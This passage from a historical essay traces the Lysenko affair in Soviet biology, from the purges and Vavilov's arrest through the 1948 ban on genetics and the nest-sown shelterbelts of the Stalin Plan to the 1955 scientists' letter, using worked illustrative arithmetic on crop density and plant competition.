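Some scientists fell because a rival denounced their agronomy, and others because the police were arresting people like them in every profession. The two causes are hard to separate. Holding high office was itself dangerous in 1937–38. Khrushchev said in 1956 that the state had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidates of the party's Central Committee chosen in 1934, a far higher share than VASKhNIL's 12 of 52. Muralov was also in danger because of his brother Nikolai, an old ally of Stalin's rival Leon Trotsky, who had been tried in a Moscow show trial that January and then shot. Lysenko's complaint in April may have made no difference to Muralov's fate.

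The fact that the dead had opposed Lysenko does not prove much either. Borinskaya and colleagues write that most geneticists and agronomists opposed him, and that nobody has exact figures for how many of them the state shot. If three-quarters of the academicians were against him, police who picked 12 academicians at random would have picked nine of his opponents on average. A better test would compare the arrest rates of his opponents and his supporters at the same rank. Tulaikov's case is closer to a denunciation over agronomy, but the quarrel was about ploughing, and Lysenko was not the only agronomist whose allies called their rivals saboteurs.

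More evidence survives about Vavilov's arrest, and historians read it differently. Borinskaya and colleagues write that the complaint to Molotov prompted it. Kolchinsky (2014), in *«Cultural Revolution» in the USSR in 1929–1932*, used party archives in St Petersburg to show that the main accusations date from 1929–1932, before the struggle between geneticists and Lysenko's followers. Vavilov's accusers said that his research strategy was wrong, that he had no links with practical farming, and that he promoted theories hostile to Marxism and sympathised with bourgeois science. Kolchinsky also co-wrote Borinskaya's article, so he presumably sees no contradiction between these older accusations and a new complaint prompting the arrest.

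The police opened a secret investigation of Vavilov in 1931, and their file had filled seven volumes by the time they arrested him. Denunciations became more frequent after he and Lysenko broke off relations in 1937. This account comes from the writer Mark Popovsky, who saw the file in the 1950s, and Loskutov follows it. The Moscow Times attributes the long delay before the arrest to Stalin's fear of offending Vavilov's admirers abroad, which mattered less once war broke out.

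The old file explains why the police had a case ready, but not why they left Vavilov free through the worst of the terror and arrested him two years later. Stalin's worry about foreign opinion may account for some of the delay. By 1940, however, the police were also citing Vavilov's work against Lysenko as a ground for arrest. Lysenko and Prezent probably did not create the danger to Vavilov, but they made the police considerably more likely to act. They could do so only because Stalin was willing to treat a complaint about a scientific rival as a police matter.

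## The August 1948 session and the ban on genetics

When the Second World War ended, Vavilov was dead and Lysenko ran VASKhNIL, but his opponents still had university chairs, laboratories and journals. For three years they tried to persuade the party leadership to restrain him. Stalin decided against them, and in August 1948 the party banned genetics.

### Complaints about Lysenko, 1945–1948

In December 1945 the leaders of the USSR Academy of Sciences, the country's senior scientific body, protested against Lysenko's election to its governing presidium because of his poor scientific reputation. Biologists, including plant breeders, then sent a great many letters to the Communist Party's Central Committee. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, they complained that Lysenko behaved like a dictator, could not tolerate criticism and wanted to remove his opponents by administrative order. In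 1947 the main Soviet philosophical journal published an article against him, and leading biologists criticised his views at conferences at Moscow University in November 1947 and February 1948.

The geneticists were in a weak position. Foreign colleagues supported them, and as the Cold War began, Stalin distrusted anyone who sided with the Soviet Union's former allies. About two million people had also died in a famine in 1946–47, and the leadership needed an explanation, preferably one that blamed particular people.

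Lysenko wrote to Stalin on 27 October 1947 about his current projects, but mainly to ask for help against the geneticists. He claimed that Western genetics had nothing to do with farming and served eugenics and racism, and he asked for administrative measures in research and teaching. Geneticists in several countries had supported eugenics, so that charge had some basis, but the claim about farming was false, as Vavilov had shown in 1939 with American figures for hybrid maize.

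Stalin replied four days later. He wrote that Michurin's theory was the only scientific one in biology, that people who denied the inheritance of acquired characteristics did not deserve a long discussion, and that "the future belongs to Michurin". He also promised the party's support. Four days after that, Lysenko published his newspaper article denying that plants of one species compete.

In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, a young chemist who headed the Central Committee's science section, told a meeting of party officials that Lysenko had misused Michurin's methods and tried to suppress other approaches. His father, Andrei Zhdanov, was one of the most powerful men in the party. Lysenko complained to Stalin and offered to resign as president of VASKhNIL. According to the historian Lewis Siegelbaum, in *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*, Yuri Zhdanov had to back down and wrote a letter repenting of his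 "incorrect report".

Borinskaya and colleagues think that Lysenko was certain to win, contrary to the common belief that the geneticists almost won. Stalin's letter of October 1947 is good evidence that he had already made up his mind, but his subordinates and the scientists could not see this. Siegelbaum notes that in the scientific disputes of Stalin's last years, the experts never knew in advance which side the party would choose. Zhdanov would hardly have attacked Lysenko if he had known Stalin's decision, so it was reasonable for the geneticists to keep arguing.

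### The promise of branching wheat

One of the projects in Lysenko's letter was branching wheat, whose ear has side branches and so carries much more grain than an ordinary ear. Stalin had personally given him 200 grams of the seed in late 1946. Lysenko knew that others had tried and failed to bring this wheat into farming, but he promised to succeed in two or three years by "retraining" the plant. He told Stalin that it would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, about twenty times the 700–800 kilograms that Soviet wheat usually yielded at that time. Even in exceptionally good conditions, Soviet wheat yielded only about 2,000 kilograms.

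Some arithmetic with invented figures shows why a wheat with enormous ears can still disappoint. Suppose a branching ear carries 5 grams of grain and an ordinary one carries 1 gram. A yield of 15,000 kilograms per hectare is 1.5 kilograms per square metre, which would take 300 of the large ears on every square metre. But an ear grows that large only if its plant has plenty of light, water and nutrients. If a square metre can support just 40 such plants, with one ear each, the yield is

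40 × 5 g = 200 g per square metre, or 2,000 kg per hectare

which is what ordinary wheat gave in a very good year. A farmer who sows 300 plants in the same space gets 300 smaller ears. Lysenko, who denied such crowding, had little reason to expect this.

A few trial plots would have shown the problem within a season if someone had weighed all the grain, but a single ear would not have revealed it. In 1952 Stavropol put up a sculpture of Stalin and Lysenko in which Stalin held a head of branching wheat. The city demolished it in 1961.

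### A week in Moscow

Lysenko could not rely on the existing members of VASKhNIL, so on 15 July 1948 the government appointed 35 new academicians from a list of his supporters, without the usual election. According to Zhores Medvedev's *Stalin och Lysenko* (2003), Lysenko and Georgii Malenkov, one of Stalin's closest deputies, went to the Kremlin on the evening of 27 July to get approval for Lysenko's report. Stalin had gone through the draft himself. The organisers did not inform Nikolai Vavilov's brother Sergei, president of the USSR Academy of Sciences.

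The session ran from 31 July to 7 August. About 700 people attended, including agronomists, livestock specialists and economists as well as biologists. According to the official verbatim record, 47 of them were VASKhNIL academicians. If all 35 new appointees came, they made up about three-quarters of the academicians present.

Lysenko's report took up the first evening. He divided biology into a materialist side, his own, and an idealist side that he called "Mendelism-Morganism-Weismannism". The name referred to Gregor Mendel, the American geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, and the German biologist August Weismann, who had argued that changes to the body do not reach the reproductive cells. The next day the participants visited Lysenko's experimental station outside Moscow to see the branching wheat.

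Fifty-six people spoke in the discussion that followed, and eight of them defended genetics. Only two of the eight, Iosif Rapoport and the physiologist Boris Zavadovskii, were among the first 38 speakers. The other six spoke in the last two sittings. The organisers had not told many of Lysenko's opponents about the session, which may be one reason they spoke so late.

Rapoport worked on chemical mutagenesis, the use of chemicals to cause mutations, and argued that it could speed up breeding by giving breeders more new traits to choose from. Lysenko's supporters accused geneticists of betraying Darwin, and Rapoport answered that Lysenko's own ideas could not be reconciled with natural selection. If plants adapt directly to their conditions and pass the change on, selection has little left to explain. He also predicted that biologists would soon understand what genes were and that this would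 have great practical value. James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA less than five years later.

The evolutionary biologist Ivan Schmalhausen, one of Lysenko's main targets, denied that he represented "bourgeois science" and explained how mutation, the environment and selection together produce adaptation. He also showed that Prezent, Lysenko's chief ideologist, knew little biology.

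Vasilii Nemchinov, a statistician who headed the Timiryazev Agricultural Academy in Moscow, rejected the charge that his academy had driven out Lysenko's followers. He defended three of its staff whom they had attacked, including Petr Konstantinov, the critic of vernalization.

The eight cautiously asked for genetics to continue alongside Lysenko's biology, and they did not question his supporters' claims of success on farms. The botanist Petr Zhukovskii promised to accept Lysenko's method if it worked in practice. This caution was probably sensible if they hoped to save their laboratories, but it meant that nobody challenged the claims on which millions of peasants depended. Most of the other 48 speakers praised Lysenko's farming successes and denounced the geneticists, whom some of them called "fly breeders".

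### Tomatoes and the Central Committee

Lysenko closed the session with a speech that appears in English as *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948). He began by answering a written question about the party's attitude to his report. "The Central Committee of the Party has examined my report and approved it," he said, and the audience stood and applauded. From then on, anyone who disagreed with him about heredity was also disagreeing with the party.

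Lysenko then showed the audience some tomatoes in reply to Zhukovskii, who had doubted that a graft could pass on inheritable traits and had suggested that stray pollen might explain Lysenko's results. Lysenko had grafted a tomato with divided leaves and yellowish fruit onto one with red fruit and undivided leaves, like a potato's. He collected seed from the fruit of the lower plant. Most of it grew into plants like the lower one, but six plants had divided leaves, and several of these had yellow fruit. He argued that cross-pollination could not have caused this, because the first generation of such a cross always has red fruit.

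His argument relied on the dominance of red over yellow, a regularity that Mendelian geneticists study, and dealt with only one possible mistake. Plants with divided leaves and yellow fruit looked just like the variety he had grafted on top. He had collected that variety's seed at the same time, so a few misplaced seeds would have produced the same result. To rule out a mix-up, he would have had to keep the two lots of seed apart under independent supervision, grow ungrafted plants as a control and let another laboratory repeat the experiment.

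Lysenko saw no need for such precautions, because he thought a real science had no place for chance. He mocked Nemchinov for finding the chromosome theory easy to understand "as a statistician", and told the audience that "science is the enemy of chance". He said physics and chemistry had become exact sciences by getting rid of chance.

Three of the eight, Zhukovskii, the geneticist Sos Alikhanian and the biologist I. M. Poliakov, recanted as soon as Lysenko had finished, and their statements are in the verbatim record. The others recanted later, except for Rapoport. Anton Zhebrak, a geneticist and party member, wrote in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, that he had defended his views while the party recognised both schools, but could not do so now that the Central Committee had approved one of them. He did not claim that new evidence had changed his mind. Rapoport refused to admit to any mistakes.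 The party expelled him, and he did not return to science for about ten years.

### Dismissals and destroyed collections

The Central Committee began replacing the heads of leading institutions on 9 August, two days after the session closed. Vsevolod Stoletov, a supporter of Lysenko, took Nemchinov's place at the Timiryazev Academy. The academy also dismissed Zhebrak and Konstantinov, and Lysenko became head of its department of genetics and breeding. Konstantinov had been one of the few people to check Lysenko's yields with proper statistics. Schmalhausen lost his chair at Moscow University, where Prezent took over the biology faculty.

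On 23 August Sergei Kaftanov, the minister of higher education, ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively fought against Michurinist biology or had failed to teach students in its spirit. The geneticist Vladimir Strunnikov, who later headed an Academy of Sciences commission on the history of Soviet genetics, found that universities and colleges dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors, in the autumn of 1948 alone. He estimated that several thousand people lost their jobs, were demoted or gave up leading positions after the session. This total includes people who stayed in science in lesser posts.

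Some people left their posts without waiting for an order. Sergei Chetverikov, a pioneer of population genetics, resigned his chair in Gorky because he could not bring himself to renounce genetics. Three scientists, including the plant physiologist Dmitrii Sabinin, killed themselves. The protozoologist Iurii Polianskii, dismissed from Leningrad University, recalled in 1987 that people were less afraid for themselves than of incriminating their friends under torture.

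The Academy of Sciences suffered smaller losses than the universities. At a meeting of its presidium on 24–26 August, the academy's president, Sergei Vavilov, declared Lysenko's ideas scientifically correct, although he wrote in his diary, "Everything is so sad and shameful." In exchange, the party let the academy carry out its own purge. The presidium's resolution, translated as *Party Control of Science-Genetics* (USSR Academy of Sciences, 1948), removed senior biologists, closed genetics laboratories and rebuilt the academy's research plans around Michurinist biology. Vavilov's compromise may well have saved some careers, but it also put the authority of the country's best-known scientific institution behind a theory he did not believe.

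Officials withdrew and destroyed several textbooks, including works on Darwinism by Schmalhausen and by Aleksandr Paramonov. Laboratories also lost their mutant strains. Geneticists use the known mutations in these strains as markers for tracing other genes, and building up a set can take years of breeding. Anyone who wanted to test Lysenko's claims about heredity after 1948 would first have had to collect new strains.

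### Other sciences, and why physics escaped

In 1950 the Academy of Sciences and the Academy of Medical Sciences held similar sessions on physiology, cytology (the study of cells) and microbiology. Speakers praised Olga Lepeshinskaia, who said she had seen cells form out of unstructured living matter, and Gevork Bosh'ian, who claimed that viruses could turn into bacteria and back. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, party ideologists looked for a "Lysenko" in every discipline, someone they could treat as the only holder of the truth. Siegelbaum thinks that the party's interventions in philosophy, linguistics, physiology and political economy had less clear-cut results than its intervention in genetics.

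Physics nearly met the same fate as genetics. From 30 December 1948 to 16 March 1949, an organising committee prepared a meeting of 600 delegates in Moscow to condemn quantum physics and relativity, but it postponed the meeting several times and never held it. Borinskaya and colleagues attribute this entirely to the military importance of nuclear energy. Physicists building an atomic bomb need quantum mechanics to describe how neutrons interact with nuclei, and relativity to relate the mass lost to the energy released. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and a purge that spring could have removed some of the people doing the calculations. Lysenko had wrongly cited physics as a science that had rid itself of chance, since quantum mechanics often predicts only probabilities.

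Military importance probably does not explain everything, because Stalin needed grain too. Failure was also much easier to see in physics. If the physicists' theory had been wrong, the bomb test would have failed in front of officials who knew who had designed it. When an agronomist's theory is wrong, thousands of farms harvest somewhat less than they could have, and he can blame drought, lazy managers or, as Lysenko did, saboteurs.

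### Breeders under a false label

Zavadovskii had told the session that farmers sowed millions of hectares with wheat and rye varieties developed by geneticists. Lysenko replied that the best-known old wheats, such as Lutescens 062 and Ukrainka, came from local peasant varieties. Breeders had picked out the best plants and multiplied them, a method already used in the early nineteenth century, before Mendel. Lysenko was right that this kind of selection does not need genetics.

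Suppose a breeder crosses two different wheats to combine three recessive traits, each controlled by a separate gene, and every first-generation plant carries one copy of each. In the second generation, on average only one plant in 64 will show all three traits. The chance that none of n plants shows all three is (63/64)ⁿ, so the breeder needs about 190 plants for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A breeder who grows 30 plants will probably find none, and may wrongly conclude that the cross was useless.

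Pavel Luk'ianenko used Vavilov's seed collection to breed wheat this way in Krasnodar, in southern Russia, where he had seen leaf rust destroy a large part of the 1932 harvest. In 1935 his wife and colleague, Polina Luk'ianenko, crossed an American wheat with an Argentine one that had inherited short straw from Japanese ancestors. Short, stiff straw can hold up a heavy ear without falling over. In 1953, after 18 years and a wartime evacuation, this work led to a variety called Bezostaia-4, which Luk'ianenko then used to breed Bezostaia-1. The best farms harvested up to 6,000 kilograms per hectare from Bezostaia-1. Lysenko had promised two and a half times that yield from branching wheat within two or three years. By the late 1960s Bezostaia-1 covered at least 13 million hectares in the Soviet Union and abroad.

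At the 1948 session, Luk'ianenko said that his work was based on Michurinist agrobiology. Eichfeld, who had succeeded Vavilov at the Institute of Plant Industry and knew well what genetics did for breeders, also credited Lysenko's methods. Other scientists added a few Lysenkoist paragraphs to their articles or worded their research plans so that censors would pass them. Luk'ianenko never criticised Lysenko in public, and he worked about 1,200 kilometres from Moscow, which probably helped protect him. His claim may have been partly true, since after the war his station also sowed winter wheat in spring and spring wheat in autumn, possibly under Lysenko's influence.

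Breeders who called their work Michurinist saved good breeding programmes and, eventually, a great deal of grain. But the label also made it nearly impossible for officials to find out which methods worked. For example, ten breeding stations might use planned crosses and six of them produce a good new wheat, while ten others try to retrain plants and all fail. If all twenty called themselves Michurinist, a minister reading their reports would count six successes for Michurinist biology and none for genetics. He would have good reason to protect Lysenko and no reason to move money from the second group to the first.

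Variety trials could not correct this mistake, because they recorded a wheat's yield but not how it was bred. The false credit lasted for decades. In an interview published in 1989, the former agriculture minister Ivan Benediktov called Luk'ianenko a devoted pupil of Lysenko and credited Lysenko and his supporters with the crops that still dominated Soviet fields. People who had worked with Luk'ianenko denied that he was ever Lysenko's pupil and remembered that he kept Vavilov's books on display in his office.

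## Nest-sown shelterbelts and the denial of competition between plants

Ten weeks after the August session, the Soviet government adopted a plan to plant millions of hectares of trees on the steppe. It told farms to sow many of the trees in dense clusters, a method that relied on Lysenko's claim that plants of one species do not compete.

### The claim and its critics

*Trofim Lysenko's "New Doctrine of the Species"* (Vinarski, 2024) dates Lysenko's first attack on the idea of intraspecific competition to a November 1945 lecture to staff of the state breeding stations. In the autumn of 1947 he made the argument in the press. A wolf eats hares, he said, but a hare eats grass and not other hares, and in the same way weeds rob wheat but wheat does not hamper wheat. He held that nature never produces too many plants of one species, except by accident, on small plots and for a short time. When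 crowded seedlings died, he said that the group had first held the ground against weeds and that the surplus plants then gave way for the good of the rest.

Lysenko based much of his case against competition within a species on the idea's link with Malthus. In his 1948 report he quoted Friedrich Engels, who had mocked Darwin for carrying the economists' idea of competition into nature. But the idea's origin has no bearing on whether two seedlings shade each other. Lysenko also argued that a struggle within a species would only weaken all the rivals, so it could not drive evolution. He misunderstood natural selection, which depends on some plants leaving more seed than their neighbours, even if crowding makes every plant smaller.

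Ivan Schmalhausen, the plant physiologist Dmitrii Sabinin, the biogeographer Aleksandr Formozov and Sergei Iudintsev, dean of biology at Moscow University, published their reply on 29 November 1947. Three of them had worked on related problems. Schmalhausen's theory of evolution depended on differences in survival among members of one species, Formozov had studied how animals fare when deep snow cuts off their food, and Sabinin worked on how roots take up minerals, which neighbouring plants have to draw from the same soil. Soviet critics had to argue for competition while rejecting Malthus, the economist who had suggested it to Darwin, because his doctrine was what Vinarski calls a red line that no Soviet biologist could cross.

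In the 1920s, the botanist and forester Vladimir Sukachev tested whether plants of the same species compete. He planted several strains of common dandelion at wide and at close spacing. More plants died in the crowded beds, and a different strain survived best at each spacing. Lysenko based his cluster method on his work with another dandelion, kok-saghyz, which Soviet farms grew for rubber.

Vinarski cites a suggestion by the historian Alexei Kouprianov that Lysenko denied competition between plants partly because he had proposed sowing crops and trees in clusters. If so, Lysenko changed his biology to fit a farming method that he had not properly tested.

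### What happens when plants crowd one another

Ecologists measure crowding by sowing one species at many densities and weighing the plants. In the 1950s Tatuo Kira and his colleagues in Osaka fitted such results with a simple formula:

1/w = 1/w₀ + N/Y

Here w is the average mass of a plant, N is the number of plants per square metre, w₀ is the mass of a plant growing alone, and Y is the greatest total mass a square metre of the ground can support. When there are few plants, the last term is tiny and each plant grows almost as large as it would alone. When there are many, the last term dominates and w is close to Y/N, so doubling the number of plants roughly halves the mass of each. As N increases, the total mass, N × w, rises towards Y and levels off. Y depends on light, water and nutrients, so sowing more seed does not raise it.

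Consider a poor steppe field, with invented figures, where a lone wheat plant would reach 6 grams above ground and a square metre can support 300 grams. To get from total mass to grain, we need to allow for the stem and leaves that a plant must build before it can fill an ear. Suppose the first 0.1 grams of each plant carry no grain and 35 per cent of everything above that is grain. The grain per square metre is then

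G = 0.35 × (N × w − 0.1 × N)

With 300 plants per square metre, 1/w = 1/6 + 300/300, so w is about 0.86 grams and the total mass is 257 grams per square metre. The grain yield is 0.35 × (257 − 30) = 79.5 grams per square metre, or 795 kilograms per hectare. If a seed weighs 40 milligrams, 300 seeds per square metre is 120 kilograms per hectare, the sowing rate used earlier for vernalized wheat.

| Plants per m² | Total mass (kg/ha) | Grain (kg/ha) | Seed sown (kg/ha) | Grain left after seed (kg/ha) |
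|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 665 | 40 | 625 |
| 300 | 2,571 | 795 | 120 | 675 |
| 600 | 2,769 | 759 | 240 | 519 |
| 1,200 | 2,880 | 588 | 480 | 108 |
| 2,400 | 2,939 | 189 | 960 | −771 |

The total mass rises in every row, but the grain peaks at about 340 plants. Going from 300 plants to 600 adds only 20 grams of total mass per square metre, while the extra plants need 30 grams for their stems and leaves. Doubling the seed therefore reduces the harvest slightly, and the extra seed is itself a large loss of grain. Yields in real fields can be even lower, because crowded stems grow thin and fall over, fungal diseases spread more easily, and on dry ground a dense crop may use up the soil's water before the grain fills.

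Denser sowing raises yield when the ground is not yet full. In the example, going from 100 plants to 300 adds 130 kilograms of grain per hectare. A farmer may also have good reason to sow more thickly when seed is poor, when weeds are a serious problem, or when late sowing leaves plants less time to produce side stems. Water and fertiliser raise Y, and breeders can change how well a plant copes with neighbours. American farmers have greatly increased the density of their maize since the 1930s, using hybrids bred to tolerate crowding. So advice to sow more densely can be right, and a farmer can test it on a few strips of land. Farmers who have worked the same fields for generations are usually fairly close to the peak already.

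In a stand that is crowded from the start, many plants die. The tallest overtop the smallest, which then run short of light, and ecologists call the process self-thinning. In 1963 Kyoji Yoda and his colleagues reported that the average mass of the survivors follows a rule of the form

w = c × N^(−3/2)

where c depends on the species. If three-quarters of the plants die, so that N falls to a quarter, the survivors average eight times their earlier mass and the total doubles. Later researchers have disputed the exact exponent, but not that crowded stands thin themselves as the survivors grow.

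Lysenko had therefore observed a real process, which he, like ecologists, called self-thinning. His explanation makes a different prediction from theirs. If surplus seedlings die to help the others, the survivors of a crowd should do better than plants of the same age that had room from the start. In most crops and plantations, the survivors are smaller. Exceptions occur in harsh places, where neighbours can shelter a seedling from sun or wind, and the dry steppe might have been one such place. That possibility would have justified a trial with clusters and ordinary rows planted side by side.

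### The plan of October 1948

On 20 October 1948 the Soviet government and Communist Party adopted a plan for shelterbelts, crop rotations and ponds, which propagandists soon called the Stalin Plan for the Transformation of Nature. A shelterbelt is a long strip of trees that slows the wind, so that nearby fields lose less soil and moisture. Josephson's *The Stalin Plan for the Transformation of Nature* describes the plan as a belated answer to the drought of 1946 that called for 5.7 million hectares of forest. Diggs's *Soviets Adopt Stalin's Plan for the Transformation of Nature* (2023) gives 15 million acres (about 6 million hectares), which would protect some 120 million hectares of farmland.

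Planting shelterbelts was a respectable idea. Russian foresters had experimented with them in the nineteenth century, and the US government planted them on the Great Plains in the 1930s, after the dust storms. According to Soviet figures, which Josephson warns were often exaggerated, more than 468,000 hectares of shelterbelts were planted on collective farms between 1927 and 1941. But many politicians, apparently including Stalin, also believed that enough trees would change the climate of the whole steppe. Diggs notes that there is almost no evidence that shelterbelts raise a region's rainfall by much.

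Historians disagree about how far the plan was Lysenko's. Josephson describes it as Lysenkoist, because it assumed that people could remake plants and land together. He also reports that Stephen Brain credits foresters and other specialists, who had convinced Stalin that careful planting could fight drought, and thinks that Lysenko joined them later. Brain's account fits the dates better, since Stalin signed a decree on shelterbelts for the Volga region in 1932, long before Lysenko expressed any views on trees.

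Lysenko contributed the method of sowing them. Workers put acorns in "nests" of five spots arranged like a plus sign. The seedlings were supposed to hold off the weeds together, after which most would die and leave the strongest to grow. The method was also attractive for farms short of labour, since they would not have to send workers to weed or thin the young oaks if it worked.

Collective farms sowed their first nests in 1949 and ploughed 162,300 hectares of fallow land for planting the next year, according to the CIA's *Most Kolkhozes Successfully Initiate the Stalin Plan for the Transformation of Nature*. Diggs writes that by the end of 1949 trees stood on 1.2 million acres (nearly 500,000 hectares), considerably more than expected. In 1950 and 1951 planting fell behind schedule. The farms were to plant most of their share at their own expense, and the peasants were already overworked.

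### Counting the survivors

By 1951 nearly half the trees planted in 1949 had died, according to Diggs. Josephson reports that more than half the seedlings planted between 1949 and 1953 died, that less than half of the planned area received any trees, and that the eight great belts the state planted itself were only 46 per cent complete. Diggs cites a later estimate that about 10 per cent of all the trees survived. These figures are roughly consistent, because trees went on dying after the early counts. The surviving belts covered about 1.2 million of the 15 million planned acres, or 8 per cent, mostly in the moister wooded steppe and in Ukraine.

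Counts of dead trees are a poor measure of how well the nest method worked, because Lysenko expected most of the seedlings to die. If 80 per cent of the seedlings died, every nest of five might have kept one healthy oak, making the belt a complete success, or one nest in five might have kept all its seedlings and the others none, leaving large gaps. To tell these cases apart, an inspector would have had to count the nests with no living tree. The doctrine also gave managers an excuse, since for a year or two they could describe a dying belt as thinning itself as planned.

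Sukachev's evidence avoids this problem because self-thinning cannot account for the loss of every tree. He recorded that by September 1951 all the trees sown in nests in the Ural territories were dead. Competition for water can kill a whole nest. Suppose each of five seedlings needs 20 litres to survive a dry summer and the soil under the nest holds 60. If two die early, the other three have enough. If all five draw equally, each gets 12 litres and they all die. Self-thinning saves a crowded stand only when some plants get ahead of the others in time, and on dry ground the water may run out first.

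These figures are not enough to determine how many of the deaths across the steppe were due to nests. Diggs blames drought, neglect, poor watering and unsuitable planting stock, and does not mention the nests. The University of Pittsburgh Press's summary of Brain's book *Song of the Forest* blames the dismal results on orders to follow Lysenko's methods. Sukachev's figure comes from one region with harsh winters, and without a count of ordinary rows planted there in the same years, some of the blame must go to the site. The same kind of comparison was missing for vernalization.

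Oak belts could survive on the steppe, however. Manaenkov (2024) reports that foresters planted oak widely in the dry steppe and semi-desert from the 1950s to the 1970s, and that such stands can last 40 to 60 years. Foresters from the agricultural university and a research institute designed and planted their own belts near Kharkiv, Ukraine, in 1949–52, and these grew well enough for later researchers to study. Drought alone therefore cannot explain the losses, though Kharkiv is moister than much of the land covered by the plan.

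### Foresters, the *Botanical Journal* and the end of the plan

Foresters could not easily attack the method in public. The government forbade newspapers to print critical reports on the tree planting. Those who disagreed mostly worked inside the system, using their own designs where they could, recording what survived, and arguing with their superiors. The University of Pittsburgh Press summary mentions a peasant workforce that did not much care for the project and fighting between agencies. The foresters Brain describes had an advantage over the geneticists, because Stalin wanted their trees and needed people who could grow them.

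Sukachev, a leading authority on forests, also edited the *Botanical Journal*. In late 1952 the journal published an article against Lysenko's ideas about species by Nikolai Turbin, who had supported Lysenko at the August session. Vinarski calls it the first public statement against Lysenko in the Soviet Union since that session. By then Lysenko was claiming, in an article that *Pravda* had reprinted, that one species could produce another in a single leap, and his denial of competition was part of the same theory. Sukachev followed in 1953 with a long article on relations between plants of the same species and of different species. The two articles opened a debate in the journals that lasted until 1955.

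Turbin called the theory a "new doctrine of the species", a phrase that Lysenko did not use. Vinarski thinks Turbin chose it deliberately to echo the "new doctrine of language" of the linguist Nikolai Marr, which Stalin had discredited in 1950, and to hint that Lysenko might be next. Historians whom Vinarski cites believe that Stalin approved the criticism in advance because he had begun to resent Lysenko's claim to be the final judge in biology. If they are right, the death of the oaks had little to do with the timing. Sukachev had his figures from the Urals by the autumn of 1951, but more than a year passed before the journal could attack the theory behind the nests.

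Stalin died in March 1953, and the government soon dismissed the committee in charge of the planting. Josephson attributes the end of the wider plan to its cost, to a more realistic view of what Soviet engineers could do, and probably to the loss of Stalin's backing. Many farms then left their belts unfinished or untended, and more trees died as a result. Some farms whose belts survived got better harvests.

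### Target or beliefs?

The planting did harm mainly by wasting labour, seed and land, and it seems to have killed few people. The dams and canals that officials attached to the plan were far deadlier because the state built them with prisoners, but beliefs about how oaks grow did not cause those deaths.

If the planners had kept the same target but accepted that plants compete, they would have sown rows instead of nests and saved some trees. But farms would still have had to plant millions of hectares in a few years with too few workers, and many of the belts in the driest regions would have failed anyway. A less demanding target would have allowed the government to begin with a few hundred hectares in each region, even if it still denied competition. The nests in the Urals would still have died by 1951, but the losses would have been limited to trial plots.

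The area lost is the area planted multiplied by the share that fails. Suppose, for illustration, that farms plant 2 million hectares and 60 per cent fail when sown in nests, against 40 per cent in rows. Sowing in rows would reduce the loss by 400,000 hectares, while planting only a quarter of the area, still in nests, would reduce it by 900,000. On assumptions like these, the planting target did more of the damage than the false belief about competition, which raised the failure rate. But a false belief about climate had also helped to set the size of the target. Planners who knew that trees would not bring rain would have had much less reason to want so many of them in Kazakhstan.

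People survived this failure because they did not depend on the trees for food. The belts were to take up only about a twentieth of the land they protected, and grain still grew on the rest. Officials collected a share of the expected grain harvest, but they did not do this with oaks. In 1958, Chinese officials applied the same idea to rice and wheat, crowding the crops that people needed for food.

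## How Soviet genetics was restored

In 1951 the party expelled Isai Prezent, Lysenko's chief ideologist, on serious political charges, and he lost all his posts. Nikolai Turbin attacked Lysenko's theory of species in late 1952. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, Stalin had heard about Lysenko's failures and reportedly said that Lysenko "should be forced to love criticism". But genetics did not fully return to Soviet teaching until after October 1964.

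### Permission to criticise one theory

Vladimir Aleksandrov, a cytologist in Leningrad, took notes on events and conversations during these years. His memoir, *Difficult Years of Soviet Biology* (1993), describes two articles against Lysenko in the *Botanical Journal* that surprised biologists as much by who wrote them as by their contents. Nobody had heard of Ivanov, and everyone knew Turbin as a loyal Lysenkoist. The ministerial order that made Prezent dean of biology in Moscow in 1948 had also made Turbin dean in Leningrad, and Turbin's 1950 genetics textbook denied that genes exist.

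Aleksandrov thinks that Turbin had believed in Michurinist biology because of his poor training, and changed his mind as he read more. In 1954 Turbin still insisted publicly that Lysenko's theory of species was the only part of Michurinist biology he rejected. Meanwhile V. S. Fedorov, a lecturer in his department, was teaching classical genetics to a small group of staff and students. In 1957 Turbin finally wrote that there was nothing idealist about the term "gene".

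### The letter of 1955

Stalin died in March 1953. Lysenko won Khrushchev's support by promising him large increases in yield, as he had promised Stalin. But the censors had become less strict, and researchers and farm workers sent the authorities many letters about Lysenko's methods. When the letters had no effect, Aleksandrov and two colleagues, the botanist Daniil Lebedev and the geneticist Iurii Olenov, wrote one together and collected signatures for it.

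They sent their 21-page letter to the Presidium of the Central Committee, the party's highest body, on 11 October 1955. It described the state of Soviet biology and criticised Lysenko's theories and farming methods. Physicists, mathematicians and agricultural scientists sent statements in support. More than 300 people signed in all, including the future Nobel laureates Lev Landau, Igor Tamm and Vitaly Ginzburg. Iulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, who were building the country's nuclear weapons, also signed, as did Mstislav Keldysh, a leader of its space programme. Borinskaya and colleagues write that many scientists had come to see Lysenko as a threat to the country's reputation and defence as well as to biology. Watson and Crick's 1953 work on DNA had also made it clear to people outside biology that Lysenko was wrong about heredity.

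Khrushchev reportedly called the letter outrageous. Vsevolod Stoletov, who had taken over the Timiryazev Academy in the purge of 1948 and was now a deputy minister, suggested a broad scientific discussion, which he expected Lysenko's side to win. Instead, the letter gained more supporters. Lysenko lost the presidency of VASKhNIL in 1956.

Some critics also attacked Lysenko's handling of evidence. The *Letter to the presidium of the Communist party central Committee* (1956), dated 1 April, objected to the contempt that he and his followers showed for physical and mathematical methods in biology. The same contempt had let him ignore Petr Konstantinov's yield figures twenty years earlier.

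Lysenko kept more influence after losing the presidency than his critics had hoped. He remained head of the Institute of Genetics and Khrushchev's personal adviser on agriculture, and the academy's next president was Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the August 1948 session. In December 1958 *Pravda* attacked the *Botanical Journal*, and the authorities then replaced its editors, including Vladimir Sukachev. Lysenko returned as president of VASKhNIL in 1961. When he stepped down again the following year, one of his supporters, Mikhail Olshansky, succeeded him.

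### Laboratories under other names

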